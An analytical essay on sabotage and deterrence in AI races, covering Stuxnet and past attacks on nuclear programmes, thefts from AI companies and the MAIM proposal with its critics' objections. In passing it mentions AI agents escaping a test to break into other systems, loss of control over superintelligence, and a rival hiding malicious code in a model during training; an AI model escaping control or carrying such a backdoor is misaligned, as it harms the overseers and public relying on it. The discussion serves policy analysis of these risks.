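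If all the machines had been equally productive and the broken ones had stood idle for a year, Iran would have lost a ninth of a year's output, or about 40 days. It would have lost more if engineers had also stopped healthy machines while they looked for the fault. The Obama administration's estimate was much higher, at 18 months to two years, the *New York Times* reported in 2012. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* also accepts that the worm significantly disrupted Iran's programme, relying on an earlier report in the same newspaper.

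Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, which also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The stockpile might have grown faster without the worm, so this growth does not prove that Stuxnet failed, but it is hard to reconcile with a lasting setback.

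Barzashka (2013) goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive and suggesting that the 2009 version of the worm may even have benefited Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) explains that the worm exposed weaknesses the Iranians might otherwise have missed. The number of centrifuges rose after the worm was discovered, but Iran was expanding its programme anyway, so the discovery may not have caused the rise.

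Lindsay draws a different lesson from Stuxnet, arguing that such a cyberweapon is so complex to build that it slightly favours stronger states over weaker ones. This bears on Münster's model, in which the followers who threaten a large lead are poor at production but good at sabotage. Stuxnet suggests that few of them could manage an elaborate cyberattack, which requires detailed knowledge of the target and is harder to carry out than a missile or drone strike.

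### When an attack gains more time

The three sabotage cases belong to a larger set. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft left some Iraqi plants undamaged because the United States did not know they existed.

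*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains why Israel's raids on Iraq and later Syria were easier than a strike on Iran would be. Each target had concentrated its work at one site and depended on foreign help. That dependence meant an attack could also do indirect damage, as when France refused to assist Iraq any further. Iran had spread out its facilities, may have hidden some of them, and had enough trained people to rebuild. Replacing a bombed laboratory can take years if the equipment comes from abroad, but only months if the engineers who built it are still at work.

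An attacker therefore does best to strike early, long before the target is dangerous. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because an early strike is also the hardest to justify in international law. An early strike may also provoke a programme that would otherwise have come to nothing, as happened after the attack on Osirak if Reiter is right about the reactor.

Waiting to attack a nuclear programme has its own risk, because an attack on a more advanced programme may backfire. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered every step has invested more, can rebuild faster and may conclude that it needs a bomb to prevent another attack. For states between these extremes, an attack could have either effect. The brief presents this as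 a plausible hypothesis, which would be hard to test with so few cases.

In the tournament models, sabotage leaves the prize unchanged, but the attack on Osirak seems to have raised the value Saddam placed on the prize. In the two-player lottery, an attack that doubles the value of the prize for both sides also doubles their effort. If the target reacts strongly enough, it may end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack.

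### Who was ahead

The attackers in the three sabotage cases were ahead of their targets, although the Allies could not be sure of this at the time. In the fourth case, the Soviet Union was the follower and chose to steal. Fuhrmann's survey allows a broader comparison because it includes plans that no one carried out.

| Target | Attacker or possible attacker | What happened | Side that was ahead |
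|---|---|---|---|
| German heavy water in Norway, 1942–44 | Allies | Repeated attacks | Attacker |
| China, early 1960s | United States | Considered | Attacker |
| Israel's reactor at Dimona, 1967 | Egypt | Planned | Target |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Considered | Attacker |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Destroyed | Attacker |
| Enrichment plant at Kahuta, Pakistan, 1980s | India | Approved, then called off | Attacker |
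| Indian nuclear sites, 1984 | Pakistan | Considered | Target |
| Dimona, 1991 | Iraq | Missiles missed | Target |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Destroyed | Attacker |
| Natanz, Iran, from 2009 | United States and Israel, by most accounts | Damaged | Attacker |

A follower attacked a leader in only one of these ten cases, and the attack failed. The contest differed from the one in Münster's result, which this pattern seems to reverse. Nuclear states were usually trying to keep others out, much as the front two players in Gürtler and Münster's race push back a straggler before it can profit from their rivalry. Leaders also tend to have better aircraft and intelligence, and less to fear from retaliation. Some weaker states wanted to attack but could not. After the Osirak raid, Libya looked for help with a strike on Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest.

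Other states also had trouble finding partners. Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq to Iran in 1977, but Iran declined until it was at war with Iraq. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help against a South African plant in the 1970s and did not get it. India hoped to act with Israel against Kahuta. None of these efforts led to a joint attack, though each of the states involved might have gained from the result. One explanation is free riding. Another is that the states disagreed about the danger, since Fuhrmann finds that a state is much more likely to attack a target if the two have a history of violent conflict.

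The nuclear record is therefore a weak analogy for the AI case that matters most, in which a state fears a rival's dominance and attacks a project ahead of its own. Hardly any attacks in that record were of this kind. Several were by a leader on a follower, which would be a reason for the followers in AI to worry too.

### Theft from AI companies

Most of the confirmed or alleged cases involving AI are thefts. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government,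 but not that a government ordered it. The verdict therefore does not establish a state operation like the Soviet one at Los Alamos.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering its developer's systems, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has accused one of the three, DeepSeek, of copying its models in the same way. These accusations rest mainly on the developers' own evidence and concern companies rather than governments.

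Both kinds of theft help the follower without damaging the leader's work. They can still hurt the leader, which earns less from its research when others get it cheaply. How much time they save the follower is as uncertain as it was for the Soviet bomb. Stolen files may describe methods that the follower lacks the equipment to use, and training a model on another's answers does not automatically give the follower the skills of the people who built the original.

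Intrusions have a wider range of culprits. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees emails with malicious attachments, and that its defences had blocked them. The group was apparently seeking access rather than trying to cause damage. A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 stole details of its technology, but the company believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations in which the attackers, which it called a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude as a tool rather than targeting it.

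Accidents in testing are a separate category. If a company's AI agents escape a test and break into someone else's systems, the victim may at first see much the same signs as in an attack by a state. But no rival is trying to win a contest, so the accident is evidence about how well the developer controls its systems, not about how willing states are to use sabotage.

### Attacks on data centres

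The clearest physical attack took place in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost access to its cloud services. The strikes required far less technical skill than Stuxnet. These were general commercial data centres, and the strikes were part of a wider exchange of attacks across the Gulf. There is no good evidence that the attacker meant to hold back an American AI project, which would have had most of its computers elsewhere.

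None of these cases confirms that a state has sabotaged a frontier AI project (one developing the most capable models) to slow it down, but this is only limited evidence that states have held back. Stuxnet operated for about a year before outsiders discovered it, and AI developers have commercial reasons not to publicise their failures. Training a large model can also go wrong without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for its own error.

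Sabotage that the victim mistakes for a fault can delay a project, but it cannot warn anyone. MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, works only if the leader believes the threat before making the bid. So far, no state has provided a public example of such sabotage.

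## The case that threats of sabotage can restrain a bid for AI dominance

A state that expects its rivals to wreck a project may decide not to start it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack.

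### Why rivals would want to stop a monopoly

The argument starts from the possibility that only one state has superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, that state could use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop weapons, and field each advance before its rivals could counter the last. It might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully.

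A state that builds superintelligence and then loses control of it also threatens everyone, including its own allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors think both dangers are acute in what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and leave people little chance to notice something going wrong.

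The reasoning applies to whichever country is ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that accompanied the paper, describes a case in which China is close to superintelligence and the United States threatens cyberattacks on its data centres. If the United States got close first, China could be expected to respond in the same way, and so could Russia, which has little chance of winning the race itself.

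### Why an AI project is easy to hit and hard to protect

The most capable models are trained in data centres that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The developer has to protect all of these weak points because an attacker can choose which to target.

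Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

1. Espionage, which at this stage serves to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the project without revealing that anyone has interfered, as Stuxnet did in Iran.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the services they depend on.
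4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They treat physical attacks as a last resort that states would probably not need, and they want governments to develop better cyberattacks to avoid escalating that far.

The obvious defence against missiles is to put the data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a huge computer underground is difficult, and so is replacing its chips when better ones appear. A buried data centre would still need power and staff, so rivals could still sabotage it by means short of a missile strike.

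The time needed to build a protected site may matter more than the money. A developer that waits years for the site could lose its lead, and one that keeps working in an ordinary building stays exposed to sabotage in the meantime. Rivals might also notice the excavation and conclude that the developer was preparing to ignore their threats.

### When a threat is enough

A simple calculation shows how these claims fit together. Suppose AI dominance is worth 100 to the leader, who spends 20 on a bid for it whether or not the bid succeeds. If the leader makes no bid, everyone keeps what they have, which counts as zero. Each rival loses 100 if the bid succeeds, and can spend 5 on an attack that has a 50% chance of stopping it, independently of any other attack.

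An attack by a single rival is worth 50 to that rival, ten times its cost. If one attack is already certain, a second is worth 25 to the rival that adds it, and a third is worth 12.5. Even the third is worth more than its cost of 5, so all three rivals will attack, even if each knows that the others will. Each has so much to lose that, unlike the followers in the earlier lottery example, it would rather add its own attack than free-ride on the others.

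The leader can also buy protection that lowers each attack's chance of success from 50% to 30%. The table shows the leader's expected gain from making a bid.

| Rivals able to attack | Chance that an unprotected bid succeeds | Gain without protection | Gain if protection costs 20 | Gain if protection costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −7.5 | −5.7 | 4.3 |

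If protection costs 20, three capable rivals are enough to deter a bid, so none of them has to attack. With only two, the leader makes a bid and both rivals attack. The same capabilities can therefore prevent a race or lead to both a race and sabotage. If protection costs only 10, the leader makes a bid even against three rivals. Much of the case for MAIM thus depends on the estimate that protecting a data centre is slow and expensive.

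Like the contest models in which followers attack the leader, MAIM assumes that rivals can see who is ahead, that more than one of them can attack, and that an attack costs far less than the damage it does. MAIM also needs followers who are better at sabotage than at production. Such followers could cancel a much larger lead in Münster's tournament. A state with a weak AI industry may still have skilled hackers and accurate missiles.

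In most of those models contestants carry out sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on their readiness to do so. A threat could not restrain the leader in Münster's tournament, because everyone moves at the same time. The nearest precedent is Gürtler and Münster's three-player race, in which fear of attack stops everyone from taking the first step, but only until the final round.

### Preventing instead of retaliating

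MAD deters an attack by threatening to punish it. Retaliation would not undo the damage once the missiles had landed, so each side has had to convince the other that it would retaliate anyway. MAIM's threat is easier to believe in this respect, because the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, and a state that believed its survival was at stake would still want to do this when the time came.

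Hendrycks and Khoja also conclude that a leader that expects somebody to disable its project has a reason not to start it, even if the leader could never prove who was responsible.

The TIME article says that destabilising projects should provoke "retaliation", a word that can obscure the difference from MAD. The retaliation would be a response to the project itself, since the rival would not yet have attacked anyone.

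MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, while Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Past attacks on nuclear facilities usually caused only modest delays, so a state might have to carry out its threat more than once.

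### Whether MAIM already exists and how to make it stable

The proposal claims that MAIM is already the default situation among AI powers, whether or not anyone planned it, and that states can make it stable. These claims need different evidence.

Accounts of the first claim differ on timing. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their summary that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while the article in TIME says that states may soon enter such a situation and will come to treat it as the default. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to vulnerability and the second to deterrence, since a project can be vulnerable today even if its owner does not yet take the threat of sabotage seriously enough to be restrained by it.

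The United States has shown little public sign of such restraint. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article that cites the proposal to argue against American policy, reports that in September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the country was ahead of China and should stay there, adding, "Whoever wins AI wins." An executive order issued the previous November had compared the task to the Manhattan Project. Political statements are weak evidence of what a government privately fears, but nothing in these suggests that the prospect of sabotage was holding it back.

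The second claim matters because an unmanaged version of MAIM would be dangerous. A state that could not tell how close its rival was to superintelligence might attack too early or hit the wrong target. Hendrycks and Khoja call this default "unstructured preemption" and argue that the danger comes from the race itself, so it would exist without their proposal. The proposal includes several measures to reduce it:

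- **Clear escalation ladders.** Each side explains in advance how it might respond and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- **Data centres away from cities.** The nuclear powers put many of their missile silos far from large populations. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, which also makes the threat more believable.
- **Transparency.** States show each other enough to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services, which rivals can then leave alone.
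- **Verification.** Inspectors check that a site is keeping to agreed limits. AI systems might eventually do this and report only whether it complies, without revealing its owner's secrets.

States should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see this as preparation for a breakthrough. They need to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, who may not respond to threats as a cautious state would. The TIME article suggests tracking chips much as governments track uranium.

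States could begin a basic version of MAIM without a treaty, using their own spies and cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to formal agreements, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Even a state determined to press on would have to divert resources from research to protection, so the threat would slow the leader without an attack, as in the models of attack and defence.

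### Deterrence compared with racing

A state worried about a rival's progress could instead try to reach advanced AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that this is generally not in its own interest. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They build their argument by revising the payoffs to two states, using numbers that matter only for their order:

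| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only one races (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each |
| After questioning the value of winning | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |
| After adding alternatives to racing | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |

In the first row, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The second row accounts for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and preventive war, which a race makes worse because it rewards speed over caution.

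The third row reflects doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser. Dominance may require a very large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its work. In the fourth row, deterrence and especially cooperation make mutual restraint more attractive, so a state does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. But racing still does as well as restraint if the other state holds back, and better if the other state races, so a cautious government would probably race. Even without the gains from cooperation, the threat of sabotage could change this. If it lowered the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

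Proponents see time as the main benefit of deterrence. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, and laws and institutions have less time to adapt. Deterrence could slow the most advanced projects, and cooperation could make better use of the time gained.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the delay to be temporary, because better software and chips may eventually allow developers to advance without huge data centres. They are also unsure whether states should adopt deterrence. Both deterrence and a race could lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which is more likely to. They firmly recommend international cooperation.

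### What a stable threat would require

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a similar regime, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", with three other ways governments might handle advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. Their ratings are judgements based on their own analysis:

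| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They rate the threat of sabotage as safer than a national race in two respects, but rate the risk of war as high in both scenarios. They prefer an international halt and consider the risks of all the other scenarios unacceptable.

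Barnett and Scher are uncertain how likely or stable a regime based on threats would be. It would depend on breakout time, the time a state needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time. If a breakout took six months, for example, and rivals needed four months to notice it, one to decide and two to prepare an attack, they would be a month too late.

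Deterrence also needs red lines, limits that states have told one another about and can monitor. Rivals could watch for a large training run, which takes thousands of advanced chips. But they might get no warning if a developer could reach a dangerous level by making small additions to an existing model. The states making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out, and the harm they threaten must be great enough to change the other side's decision.

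A developer's security should keep terrorists and criminals from stealing advanced models, but still allow rival states to see what a project is doing and interfere with it if necessary. A developer that could keep out every foreign intelligence service would therefore undermine deterrence.

States could adjust some of these conditions by agreement. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that might have weakened nuclear deterrence. With enough monitoring and such limits, the regime would resemble the system Barnett and Scher want for enforcing a halt. Without the limits, two states that had credibly given up on dominating each other might still rush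 to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and could lose control of it.

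## Objections to deterrence by sabotage, and the replies

Critics of MAIM expect threats of sabotage to fail in two ways. The leader may go ahead because it does not believe the threat, or a rival may attack a project that was never dangerous. Even if the danger comes from the race itself, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, that does not show that threats would restrain anyone.

### Whether one state could gain a monopoly

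MAIM assumes that a lead in AI could turn into domination. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, as it did between 2022 and 2025, when by their estimate China was only about six months behind the United States. China could steal an advanced American model instead of building its own. And a country might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a rival with far better AI.

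Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research on its own, could make a gap of months decisive. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and that governments therefore cannot stake national security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

The objections about theft and nuclear weapons are harder to dismiss. A rival that can steal each new model has less reason to sabotage it, though the rival may have too few chips to make full use of what it steals. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney also doubts that even a superintelligent attacker could disable every missile. Swarms of tiny drones that blocked the launchers, for example, might still leave dozens of warheads for a counterattack.

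In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questions whether there will be a sudden breakthrough. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to check discoveries, and factories to make things, so better AI might take years to give a country an advantage over others.

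Hendrycks and Khoja's view will look stronger if the gap between countries widens as AI takes over more research, and Mazarr's will look stronger if followers keep up, by their own work or by theft. But states act on what they believe. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking show no fear of a sudden strategic defeat. Delaney expects this to change and gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. If Mazarr is right, sabotage is mostly unnecessary, but the other objections matter if rivals come to fear a monopoly.

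### Whether rivals can tell when to act

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a state could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips and conclude that the rival was making a bid for dominance, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late.

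Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms and on how efficiently a model learns from data, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Intelligence services also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites.

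Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 20 of 400 years, and spies detect 90% of these bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 19 false ones.

Whether the state attacks after an alarm depends on how much it loses by attacking. In the previous section's example, the state loses 100 if a rival's bid succeeds and 5 if it attacks, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the bid. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid exceeds 10%, so the state attacks after every alarm, and more than half of its attacks hit a harmless project. If the risk of war raises the loss from attacking to 30, the chance of a real bid has to exceed 60%, so the state ignores every alarm, including the 18 correct ones. Better intelligence would reduce both mistaken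 attacks and missed bids. If spies raised a false alarm in only 1% of the quiet years, about four alarms in five would be correct, and the state would act on them whether it lost 5 or 30 by attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could recognise the most important danger sign, a huge fleet of AI systems engaged in an intelligence recursion. They write that, in most projections, such a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. States can keep their limits somewhat vague, clarify them in regular talks and, if the talks fail, use a mild attack to show that the other side has gone too far.

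David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is less confident that anyone could draw a usable line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Five match what his colleagues Barnett and Scher require of red lines and threats. The other two are that the leader must cross the red line to do the forbidden thing, and that the leader responds to costs and benefits.

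He thinks MAIM does worst on the conditions about red lines. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot predict, for instance, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

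Abecassis also objects that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they do not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and move to inspections later. This avoids the circularity only if espionage works well enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see these more easily, but a line there would require states to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI.

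Governments could test part of this dispute before a crisis by asking analysts to estimate from outside what a developer's unreleased models can do, then comparing the estimates with the developer's own records. The surprise over DeepSeek suggests that analysts would miss things, but it is a single case, and missing a cheaper way to build a model is different from missing thousands of AI systems working on the next one.

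### Whether an attack would delay a project for long

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owners of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites. Tampering with the training itself may achieve even less, because developers track a model's performance closely and may notice the damage and go back to an earlier copy. Abecassis also doubts that a computer worm could destroy most of a country's AI chips. The worm would have to work on different kinds of machine belonging to different organisations, and operators could stop it by switching off the power.

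Abecassis has seen several tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. The two sides often sabotage each other covertly, and both slow down, but he has not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development. He calls this a limited sample. It is also weak evidence about real attacks, because the results depend on how effective the organisers and players assume sabotage to be.

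Repeated attacks could prevent a project from ever finishing. Suppose it needs 24 months of work and rivals can attack once a year. If each attack undoes six months of work, the project takes three years instead of two. If each undoes nine months, it takes five years, and if each undoes twelve, it never finishes. But a developer will usually repair the weakness an attacker has used, so the attacker needs to find a new one each time.

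How much delay is enough depends on the attacker. A six-month delay lets a rival six months behind catch up, but it only postpones defeat for a country with little AI industry of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different difficulty in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A leader that defies the threat may lose its AI project to sabotage, but obeying means giving the project up anyway. If the two losses are about equal, the leader has little reason to obey.

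Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to pay for protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also want to direct threats at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, so that developers choose safer ones. This second answer seems the better reply to Rehman and colleagues. A developer that gives up only full automation keeps its ordinary business, which an attack on its data centres could destroy, so it has more to lose by defying the threat. The answer is weaker if the red line covers all advanced AI, as it would under Abecassis's alternative, because the leader would then lose nearly as much by giving way as by being attacked.

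An attack may also reduce a model's value without delaying it. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, even though the model was finished on time.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly caused modest delays, but AI projects depend on different equipment. The time developers need to recover from power cuts, faulty hardware and failed training runs would be a better guide to how long sabotage would delay an AI project.

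### Whether the leader could deter the attack

Sabotage is an attack on another country, which can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and concealing its progress. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

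A thorough attack would also have to be very large. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues expected "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because so much would be at stake and there would be so little certainty about when to act.

Rehman and colleagues also object that a threat of sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, because the attempt to gain total dominance is the real aggression. Most governments do not yet see it that way, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change their minds as they understand what superintelligence could do, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the leader's government may disagree, and whether sabotage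 leads to war depends on how that government reacts.

One of their examples supports the case against deterrence by sabotage. To show that deterrence can work without a precise red line, they point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the power grid. If that threat explains the restraint, a similar threat might also protect data centres from sabotage.

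A saboteur who stays anonymous has less to fear. Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of identifying attackers among the weaknesses of MAIM, although, as noted earlier, the threat does not depend on identifying them. But staying anonymous limits the damage a saboteur can do, because a state can hide its part in a software fault more easily than in a missile strike. The safest attacks for the saboteur are therefore probably also the ones from which the leader recovers fastest.

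Delaney puts numbers on the whole chain of events, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |
| All three happen | 25% |

The numbers are personal judgements, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the United States backs down after an effective attack. They imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. For every three cases in which sabotage led to restraint, two would lead to a continuing confrontation between nuclear powers. Past sabotage is weak evidence of how such a confrontation would end. Iraq did not go to war over Osirak, nor Iran over Stuxnet, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

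### Why a closing window encourages an early attack

Two states that know war will hurt them both may still fight because one is about to become much stronger. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem. The rising state would promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power.

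Suppose a rising state and a declining state share 100 a year. A war now would give the winner everything for the next four years and cost each side 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so the declining state expects half of 400, minus 20, which is 180. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 10%, and a war would bring it only 10% of 300, minus 20, which is 10. The rising state would then need only leave it 10 for the remaining three years. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 this year, the declining state ends up with 110, so it attacks now. Both would do better by sharing equally for all four years, which would give each 200, but the rising state cannot commit to that.

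If the declining state's chance stayed above a third instead of falling to 10%, concessions this year could prevent the war. Mazarr's prediction of gradual progress matters here too, because many small shifts are easier to settle peacefully than one large one.

In an AI race, the leader is the rising state, and Delaney considers one way it might bind itself. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But the United States may not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would have to believe that the rule was real and would last. Limited sabotage offers another way out because it may stop the shift in power with less harm than war, though the lower harm also makes an attack more tempting.

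In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) study shifts in power that a state causes by choosing to arm. If others can see that choice, a credible threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the state can arm in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and because they know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators found no active programme for weapons of mass destruction.

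Suppose a secret bid costs the leader 20 and earns it 100 if nobody attacks. A successful bid costs the rival 100. An attack costs the rival 20 and always works. If the rival can see the project, it will attack any bid, so the leader does not start one. If the rival can see nothing, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with the leader bidding 20% of the time and the rival attacking 80% of the time. Four out of five attacks then hit a leader that has made no bid. If better methods of sabotage cut the cost of an attack to 10, nine out of ten attacks hit a leader that has made no bid. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

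This supports both sides of the argument about MAIM. With enough transparency, threats can prevent a bid without any attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but otherwise they can lead to the mistaken attacks that Arnold fears.

Leaders have reasons to avoid transparency. Arnold expects states to tighten security and spread false information that understates their progress. They may also refuse to tolerate spying, because a spy who can check a project's progress may also be able to steal its secrets. Concealment then makes rivals more suspicious. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first.

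The threat of sabotage may also make a leader hurry. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent them from striking at all. The leader therefore has a reason to finish quickly, and perhaps to skip safety tests that would leave it open to sabotage for longer. Whether hurrying works depends on how soon rivals notice, so the speed of automated research matters as much here as it does in the argument over red lines.

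### Protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed

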